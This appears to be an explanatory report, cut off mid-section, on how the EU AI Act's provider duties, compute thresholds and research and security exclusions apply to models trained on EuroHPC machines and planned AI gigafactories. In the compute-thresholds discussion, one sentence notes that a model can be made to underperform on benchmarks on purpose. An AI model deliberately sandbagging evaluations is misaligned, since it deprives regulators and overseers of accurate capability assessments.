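# How the EU AI Act's research and national-security exclusions apply to models trained on EuroHPC supercomputers and AI gigafactories

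## Background: the AI Act's rules for models and Europe's public supercomputers

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of legislation, lists it as in force alongside an amending regulation of July 2026. The Act places duties on companies and public bodies that develop AI and supply it in the EU. Meanwhile, the EU and its member countries have been buying supercomputers on which researchers, firms and public authorities can train AI models, and they now plan much larger sites.

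Public funding does not by itself determine whether the AI Act covers a model, so a model trained on a public machine faces the same tests as one trained in a commercial data centre. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) created the legal basis for the larger sites. Its first recital (a numbered explanatory paragraph that comes before the articles of an EU law) refers to the AI Act, and its article on the new sites contains no exemption from the Act's duties.

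### Systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. An AI system is the working product or tool. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. For example, a file of trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on a supercomputer's disk is a model. A chatbot that a city council builds on those weights is a system, and so is a border-control tool that an interior ministry builds on them.

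The Act's rules for AI systems depend mostly on how the systems are used. The Act bans a short list of practices, puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses such as border control, and requires some other systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI. It leaves all other systems unregulated. When the Commission drafted its proposal, it estimated that these would make up 85% of AI systems.

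The Act leaves most AI systems untouched, but the provider of a general-purpose model has certain duties once it places the model on the EU market, whatever customers later do with it. The provider is the person, company or public body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The rules for general-purpose models were added after the first draft of the Act, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. This may be why part of the Act's exclusion for defence mentions only systems.

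### What a provider of a model must do

Article 53 sets the basic duties, starting with technical documentation. According to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*, the provider must record how it trained and tested the model, include the evaluation results, keep the record up to date, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the computing resources and energy used in training. A team that trains on someone else's supercomputer will probably need some of those figures from the operator.

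The provider must give a second set of documents to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. These documents must give the companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, so that they can meet their own obligations under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis that much AI training relies on. The provider's policy must include a way to identify and respect those opt-outs.

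Finally, the provider must publish a summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template and giving enough detail to be useful. This is the only one of the four duties that produces a document for the general public.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. This matters for public computing because many publicly supported projects intend to publish their weights. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Both duties would apply to a university consortium that trains a language model on a public machine and releases it under such a licence, assuming the model is large enough to be covered and no exclusion applies.

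The relief does not apply to systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The definition of systemic risk shown beside *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers significant effects on the EU market and harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where these effects can spread at scale through products built on the model.

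Providers of such models have to notify the Commission, and Article 55 then adds four duties to those in Article 53:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. In the wording that RGPD reproduces in *Article 55*, this includes "adversarial testing", meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
- **Risk mitigation.** The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. The duty covers risks from the development of the model as well as from its release and use, which sits a little awkwardly beside the Act's exclusion for development work before release.
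- **Incident reporting.** The provider must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- **Security.** The provider must give adequate cybersecurity protection to the model and to its physical infrastructure.

Public computing complicates the security duty more than the others. Unlike a company with its own data centre, a research team on a shared supercomputer does not control the building where the model's weights are stored or the network, so it would presumably have to agree in a contract with the host how the weights are protected.

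Providers may show that they comply with both articles by following a code of practice, at least until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. None of these duties requires a provider to get a licence from the Commission before training or releasing a model.

### When the duties apply

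The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (EUbusiness, July 2025) lists three dates for models. Duties began on 2 August 2025 for providers placing new models on the market. The Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

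The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline in *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. That was six days before the enforcement powers were due to start. The regulation postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, and press coverage of a "delayed" AI Act generally refers to that postponement.

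The Omnibus did not change the dates for models, though it amended other parts of the two articles that set them. Under Article 113(b), the chapter on models still applies from 2 August 2025, and Article 111, on AI already in use, still gives older models until August 2027. Articles 53 and 55 and the three exclusions are also unchanged. The changes for model providers are minor. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate, whereas before it could approve one by a formal legal act. Providers also now have a narrow permission to process sensitive personal data when they need it to detect and correct bias.

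| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, scope (including the exclusions) and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers, including fines |
| 2 December 2027 | Main obligations for high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as border control (postponed by the Omnibus) |
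| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 August 2028 | Main obligations for high-risk systems in regulated products (postponed by the Omnibus) |

Two models trained on the same supercomputer can therefore face different compliance deadlines. If a laboratory placed one on the market in June 2025, it has until August 2027 to make that model comply. If it released the second on the market in October 2025, the duties applied immediately, although the Commission could not fine the laboratory until August 2026.

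### EuroHPC and its AI factories

Most of the EU's public supercomputing runs through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, a body the EU set up with participating states and private associations. The EU and the participating states pool money through it to buy and operate supercomputers. The EU contributes up to about €4.12 billion, which the participating states must at least match. An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputing site equipped for AI, with support services for companies and researchers. The Council of the European Union expects even the most advanced of these sites to develop "mainly middle-range AI models". For the next generation of frontier models, it foresees AI gigafactories with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have now. Private investors would mostly finance the gigafactories, and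 the EU and member states would buy a share of the computing time.

### Why public computing raises the question

The Act has three exclusions that could exempt a model trained on a public supercomputer. Article 2(3), the security exclusion, exempts areas outside EU law, member states' powers over national security, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Article 2(6), the research exclusion, exempts a system or model if its developers built it and put it into service with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose", in the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Article 2(8), the pre-release exclusion, exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service.

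The bodies that fund and use these machines are often universities, ministries and EU institutions, so nearly every project seems to fit one of the exclusions. Universities do research, defence ministries work on national security, and much of what runs on a supercomputer at any given time is unreleased models. EuroHPC's access rules add to this impression, because users from public bodies will get the EU's share of gigafactory time free of charge and the rules provide for special access conditions for security-related projects.

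But the exclusions depend on purposes and activities, which the user's legal form does not determine. A university that puts a chatbot model on the market is no longer doing only research, even if the model began as a doctoral project. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a position paper for scientists without legal training, argues that the Act's obligations could apply to researchers in many more cases than the AI community realises. Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives support for innovation and respect for the freedom of science as reasons for the research and pre-release exclusions. It is less clear how far that protection extends once a model leaves the laboratory.

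Under EuroHPC's plans, the EU may give free computing time to projects that develop open frontier models, which it will choose through a Europe-wide competition. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses, even if their projects are publicly funded and began as scientific research. The Commission helps to fund and govern the supercomputers, and it also has the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models under the Act.

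When working out which rules apply to a model, it helps to start with its size, because a model too small to count as general-purpose falls outside the Act's rules for models, no matter who made it. A system built on that model may still be subject to other requirements.

1. **Size:** did training use enough computation for the model to count as general-purpose, or as a systemic-risk model?
2. **Provider:** which person, company or public body developed the model, or had it developed, and offers it under its own name?
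3. **Release:** has the provider placed the model on the EU market, or is the work still at the stage that the pre-release exclusion covers?
4. **Research:** did the developers build the model and put it into service solely for scientific research and development?
5. **Security:** does the model, or the system around it, fall under the exclusion for defence and national security?
6. **Supervisor:** if the Act applies, which authority can enforce it against this provider?

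## The InvestAI plan and the AI gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories. Both figures included private money that the Commission hoped to attract. The early plan was for three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). In slides from the same year, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) described sites with more than 100,000 advanced processors, for models with tens of trillions of parameters.

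The Commission followed on 9 April 2025 with its AI Continent Action Plan, which made infrastructure for training advanced models a core pillar. The same day, the Commission and EuroHPC opened a consultation for anyone interested in setting up a gigafactory. It closed on 20 June with 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. The proposals were not binding, so their number is better evidence of interest than of available capital.

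The formal call took longer. In December 2025 the Commission signed a memorandum with the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. The bank is to help turn large proposals into projects that investors will fund. Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported that the call had by then slipped to early 2026. In January 2026 the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) said the call was still planned for the first quarter. EuroHPC opened it on 30 July.

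### What Regulation 2026/150 provides

The regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026 defines an AI gigafactory as a large, state-of-the-art facility that can handle the lifecycle of very large AI models, from development to large-scale inference (running finished models for many users). A gigafactory must combine AI-optimised computing with a supporting data centre, secure cloud access and specialised support services. The definition does not specify a number of processors. The figure of three to four times the most powerful AI factory comes from a recital, and EuroHPC had to turn it into a minimum size for bidders.

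A consortium builds and runs the site. It can be a group of organisations bound by a contract or a new company, and it must exist in the EU for at least five years. Its coordinator must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. The consortium designates a hosting entity to operate the site, and the coordinator signs a hosting agreement with EuroHPC that covers ownership, governance, the public share of computing time and how long that share lasts.

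The EU may contribute up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more participating states must at least match its contribution. If the infrastructure costs €3 billion, the EU can contribute at most €510 million. If the states also contribute €510 million, the consortium must provide the remaining €1.98 billion and pay all the operating costs. Under the 2026 call, it also pays for the building, utilities and site preparation, because EuroHPC excludes these from the costs on which it calculates the 17%.

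The Council allowed the EU either to invest in the equipment, in which case EuroHPC owns the corresponding part of the computing infrastructure for at least five years, or to commit in advance to buying computing time worth up to the same 17%. Access time is directly proportional to the contribution in both cases, but the number of hours may differ. If the EU invested directly in the €3 billion site, it would presumably get about 17% of the computing time and the states another 17%. If it bought time instead, it would get as many hours as €510 million buys at the agreed price.

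EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the call, said bidders could choose either form. The final call provides only for purchases, so EuroHPC will not own any of the processors. A ministry or university that trains a model on the public share will use equipment owned by the consortium or its suppliers.

### The call of July 2026

The call is for up to seven sites in two lots, each with two phases. The terms below come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

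| | Lot 1: medium-scale | Lot 2: large-scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 processors | 40,000 processors |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 processors | 100,000 processors |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site in phase 2, if available | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The widely reported minimums of 25,000 and 40,000 processors are therefore correct, but they apply only to the first phase. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), published the day the call opened, gave the size as at least 100,000 chips per site, but that minimum applies only to the large sites after they expand.

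EuroHPC also measures size differently from the 2025 plans, counting in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of an Nvidia H100, a processor launched in 2022. Newer chips do more work than an H100, so a site could meet the 100,000 minimum with far fewer physical chips. By the same measure, JUPITER, the most powerful existing AI factory, has about 24,000. A medium-scale gigafactory could open at roughly JUPITER's size, which would still be enough to pass the 10^25 FLOP mark within weeks. The gigafactory would not reach three times JUPITER's size, the scale in the Council's recital, until phase 2.

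Phase 2 depends on money that the EU has not yet approved. The EU has firmly committed €1 billion, with €400 million for the four medium sites and €600 million for the three large ones. Another €4 billion may follow after 2027, if the EU adopts its 2028–2034 budget with funds for this purpose and sets up a successor to EuroHPC. Bidders must still submit a binding roadmap to full size. It is unclear what happens to a site if its phase 2 money never arrives, since the contract commits the EU only to phase 1.

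Under the fixed sums, a large site in the €3 billion example could get the full €510 million over the two phases, but only €200 million of it would be firm. A medium site of the same cost could get at most €500 million, the ceiling for its lot, which is slightly below the 17% limit. Only €100 million of that would be firm.

Stan puts the whole programme at about €30 billion, with €20 billion from private investors and €10 billion from the EU and member states. In phase 1, the states must at least match the EU's €1 billion. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* reports that eighteen states, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, had signed the joint procurement agreement. A state can pay more than its matching share to get more computing time, but the excess must comply with EU state aid rules.

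The consortium has to raise the money for construction itself, because public payments start only once the site passes a technical audit, at most 18 months after the contract is signed. The payments then continue for five years. EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion. The public contracts give lenders and investors some assurance that the site will have paying customers.

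The public share will probably be modest at first. The bids will set the price, but suppose an hour on one H100-equivalent costs €2. The €400 million that the EU and the states would together spend on a large site in phase 1 would then buy 200 million hours. That is enough to run about 4,600 processors continuously for five years, or 11% of a site with 40,000.

In the first contract, EuroHPC reserves 50% of the public time at medium sites and 40% at large ones for ready-made services, such as access to models the site already hosts, mainly for public administrations and small companies. The rest is for managed development platforms or direct access to the hardware, where users can train their own models. EuroHPC may shift the mix by up to 10% in the first contract and more freely in later ones.

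A very large training run also needs thousands of processors at the same time, which an annual allowance of hours does not guarantee. When the public buyers ask for one undivided block of capacity for such a run, the consortium is obliged to provide it only on a "best-efforts basis". A public body with enough hours to train a frontier model might still have to negotiate with the operator over when it could use them.

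### The dispute over anchor customers

EuroHPC describes the public buyers as anchor customers, meaning large buyers whose early commitment makes a project financially viable. It also lets consortia sign up commercial anchor customers, including hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), most of which are American.

Before the call opened, the European AI Forum (2026), a non-profit that represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, warned in a March 2026 letter that Europe would have spent billions on reinforcing its own dependence if non-European hyperscalers dominated the consortia or if publicly funded capacity flowed back to them. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece that the digital-policy organisation Open Future published after the terms were public, treats the initiative as a risky bet for European sovereignty. It describes the public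 money as guaranteed demand for sites that are to run on a market-driven model.

The tender specifications require that European owners control the coordinator and that staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity run the critical operations from within the EU. Operational data must stay in the EU, under the jurisdiction of a member state. The site must also screen its users, including those who reach it through a hyperscaler. EuroHPC justifies admitting hyperscalers on commercial grounds, because they can help a site open early and cover its costs, particularly in phase 1. Bidders must then present a time-bound strategy for broadening their customer base.

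EuroHPC lets anchor customers keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they buy and the services they sell on it, and the sovereignty conditions for the site need not apply to those services. The section on sovereignty sets no maximum for the share of a site that hyperscalers may buy. Companies from any OECD country, including the United States, may join a consortium but may not coordinate it. The hardware is also likely to be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the consortia, according to the launch announcement *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*.

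The European AI Forum's concern about dependence therefore seems well founded for the commercial part of a site. It is weaker for the infrastructure itself, because European operators keep control of it whoever the customers are.

The exception for anchor customers releases them from conditions that EuroHPC wrote into a contract. It does not affect the AI Act, because a tender document cannot waive an EU regulation. An American cloud company that trained a general-purpose model at a gigafactory and placed it on the EU market would have the same duties as any other provider.

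### Deadlines and bidders

In October 2026 the EU moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers may be a poor measure of interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for contracts this large often file at the last moment.

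On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline a second time, moving it to 4 February 2027 for the medium sites but leaving it at 3 December for the large ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. Regulation 2026/150 requires a state to give its commitment before the call opens, so at least some of the national money was evidently not ready. EuroHPC also told bidders for either lot to resubmit anything they had already entered in the system.

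Several groups have made their plans public:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries.** Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda plan a joint bid under the name AI Gigafactory Northern, as Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported on 16 November. They have chosen sites in Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia) and Valmiera (Latvia) and are still looking for one in Sweden. EuroHPC accepts bids that span several countries, but at least one site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2.
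- **Spain.** The telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS, the bank Santander, the AI firm Multiverse Computing, the state investment company SETT and the Catalan government make up the Spanish bid, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The site is Móra la Nova in Catalonia. The Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land there in November, as reported in Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).
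- **Portugal.** The national development bank is steering a bid based at the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).
- **France.** The cloud company Scaleway leads a consortium called AION, whose partners include the AI company Hugging Face and the public research institute Inria. Notes by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood give its eventual goal as the equivalent of 288,000 H100s, nearly three times the minimum for a large site.

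Spain and Portugal were also discussing a joint project. They had committed €200 million to its first phase but had not reached an agreement by 21 October, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). That sum equals the matching contribution required for a large site in phase 1. Spain had secured another €50 million for phase 2, for which the EU may offer up to €800 million and expects the states to match it.

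The call for large sites closed on 3 December. As of 5 December, EuroHPC had not announced who had bid, so it is not publicly known which of these plans became formal offers.

EuroHPC has not yet selected any gigafactories under this call, so none are training models. It planned to make its awards in early 2027, according to Agence Europe, but it set that timetable before extending the deadline for the medium sites to February. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported that the sites should be working by mid-2028. Until then, developers who want EuroHPC computing time for a large model will have to use the existing supercomputers and AI factories.

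## Step one: how much training compute brings a model under the rules

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, will usually count as general-purpose, and its provider will have the basic duties of Article 53. If the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, Article 51 presumes that the model is also a systemic-risk model.

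Only the higher number is in the Act. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that disagrees with the figure should expect to have to argue against it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published at the end of July, still gives 10^23 as the threshold.

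### What makes a model general-purpose

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model gives no figure for training compute. The European Commission added one because developers can estimate compute fairly easily, whereas it could not feasibly list the required capabilities precisely. The figure is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

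The Commission earlier proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The Commission explains in a footnote why it raised the threshold to 10^23. Several of its original reference models fell below the new figure, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover. Some small university models therefore fall outside the rules because of their size, and their developers do not need the research exclusion.

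The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather is not general-purpose if that is all it can do well. This helps many scientists who use supercomputers, because their models can be large but narrow. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

By July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

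### Estimating the compute of a training run

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two of these operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four.

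Take two dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token:

- **22 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens.** 6 × (22 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about five times the lower threshold and a nineteenth of the upper one.
- **400 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens.** 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the upper threshold.

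Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token. The Commission gives the formula above only for dense models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting only active parameters for N. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published this study, but the views are those of its outside authors. If the 400-billion-parameter model activated only 20 billion parameters per token, its training would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the upper threshold.

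The formula leaves out some operations, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

Providers may use any method to estimate training compute that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, so a project that wants to stay below the upper threshold should leave a margin for error.

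### From processors to days

A provider can also start from the hardware. Rearranging the European Commission's second formula gives the length of a training run:

days = C / (processors × FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. Utilisation is the share of a processor's theoretical speed that the run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, and they put the speed of an Nvidia H100 at close to 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. The table uses that speed and 40% utilisation, and it treats JUPITER as 24,000 H100-equivalents. The three largest sizes are the minimums for planned gigafactories.

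| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 (a tenth of JUPITER) | 29 hours | 121 days |
| 24,000 (all of JUPITER) | 2.9 hours | 12.1 days |
| 25,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 40,000 | 1.7 hours | 7.2 days |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

At 20% utilisation the times double, and at 60% they fall by a third. Faster chips and lower numerical precision also shorten them. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so all of JUPITER could reach 10^25 FLOP in about six days.

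This makes systemic-risk models look easier to train on today's public machines than they are, because many projects share a supercomputer and no team normally gets all of it. At the table's settings, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million processor-hours, or roughly 3% of what JUPITER can supply in a year. One team would have to win all those hours in competition with other users, then get thousands of processors at once for weeks or months. With a tenth of the machine, it would need four months of uninterrupted running, which is the top of the two-to-four-month range that Erben and colleagues describe as usual for state-of-the-art models.

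Reaching the lower threshold takes about 69,000 processor-hours, or 1,000 processors running for three days. A mid-sized project on an existing machine could easily do that.

### Which computation counts

For a model below the upper threshold, only computation that directly updates the parameters counts. To find out whether a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, the provider needs a broader, cumulative total. The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which covers:

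- the main training run (pre-training) and later fine-tuning;
- the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including any samples the developers throw away;
- the training of any existing models whose weights the developers merge into the new one or use as its starting point.

Providers can leave out the compute used for evaluations and safety tests, failed experiments, and exploratory research that only taught the team how to train more efficiently. They can also leave out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model that a smaller model learns to imitate, a process called distillation.

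A grant of access time is therefore a poor guide to how much training compute counts under the Act. A research team may spend much of its grant on experiments that do not count. It may also start from weights that someone else trained on another machine, and the grant could then be a large underestimate.

### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the upper threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this in advance, because large training runs need planning. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, they must keep monitoring their compute use. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated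 it. How this early duty fits with the Act's exclusion for work before release is a separate problem.

Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will cross the threshold. On a public supercomputer, the date they knew may be easier to establish because the team has to apply for a specific number of hours. If the team is awarded enough hours to train a model at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period would arguably start on the day of the award.

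Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, and that it expects providers to have tested their models against both sets of criteria. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

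### Rebuttal and designation

Crossing the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue when it notifies the European Commission that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, usually because the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It must support this with evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. The provider's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

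The "most advanced models" change over time, which should help latecomers. Llama 3.1 405B passed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A public consortium that trained a model at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 would still have to notify first, but it could have a reasonable case that the model was well behind the frontier.

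The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the types of input and output. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because some risks, such as those from bias, become serious only at scale. On that reasoning, a modest model that many governments built into their public services might be designated. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

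### Modifying an existing model

Many public projects will adapt an existing open model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an organisation that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is indicative, like the 10^23 figure. It applies only to organisations other than the original provider, whose further training is part of the same model's lifecycle.

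For the 22-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute is proportional to tokens when the number of parameters stays the same, so a modifier would have to train the model on more than 1.3 trillion additional tokens to exceed that. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens of Polish legal text, for example, would use only 2.5% of the original compute.

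If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original compute, fixed limits apply instead: a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 if it is not. For example, if a developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP but published too little for anyone to work this out, the modifier would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the limit that would apply if the true figure were known. A public laboratory therefore has a reason to choose base models whose developers publish parameter and token counts.

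A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is one too, and the modifier has to notify the European Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to meet the test.

### Is compute a good measure?

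The case for using compute is largely practical. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Good evidence supports the correlation across large differences in scale. Erben and colleagues cite an analysis of 231 language models, which found that models trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting text.

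Critics reply that the link between compute and capability is too weak a basis for regulation. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that this link is becoming less predictable, as smaller models often outperform larger ones. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her work to argue that compute is not the same as capability or risk, though Cohere develops AI and so has an interest in where regulators set the threshold. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the thresholds as one-dimensional.

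The Joint Research Centre's own study contains some of the strongest evidence for the critics. In it, Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a standard mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used only about 2% as much compute as the original training. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it use more compute when it responds, and none of that compute counts as training.

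They propose using compute as a first filter and letting the Commission designate capable models that fall below it. This seems right for planning, since no one can benchmark a model that does not exist yet. It is less reassuring for small but capable models, because the Commission can designate only those it notices. A further study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would identify high-impact capabilities by combining scores from varied benchmarks into one measure. That would test capability more directly, but only after training, and developers can make a model underperform on purpose.

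Erben and colleagues support compute thresholds but recommend raising the upper one from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission can change it. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer apply to the 400-billion-parameter model above, and a team would need all of JUPITER for about four months to reach the threshold. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents could still reach it in 29 days.

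## Step two: who counts as the provider when public bodies pay for or train a model

A public body becomes a model's provider if it develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the EU market under its own name. Paying for the model or lending the computer that trains it does not by itself make the body the provider. The Act puts all its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, so public bodies that share a project need to know which of them is the provider.

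### The definition in Article 3(3)

Under Article 3(3), a provider can be any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". A ministry, a city's IT agency or a state university can therefore be a provider on the same terms as a company. An individual researcher can be one too, although few could get enough computing time to train a large model.

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and releases it on the market under their own name or trademark. If a health ministry pays a software firm to train a medical language model and releases it as the ministry's own, the ministry is the provider even though it did none of the technical work. Users don't have to pay, so a free download can count if the release meets the Act's separate test of commercial activity.

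In each basic example in the European Commission's guidelines, the provider is the body that places the model on the market. The Act's wording could also be read as making every developer a provider, even one that releases nothing, but the Commission does not read it that way. If actor B develops a model on behalf of actor A, and A releases it, A is the provider. In the ministry's case, the software firm would have no provider duties for the model, even though it did all the training.

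Universities have a financial reason to determine correctly whether they count as providers. According to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, the Act's fines mainly target companies but can also apply to public entities such as universities.

### Machine owners, funders and developers

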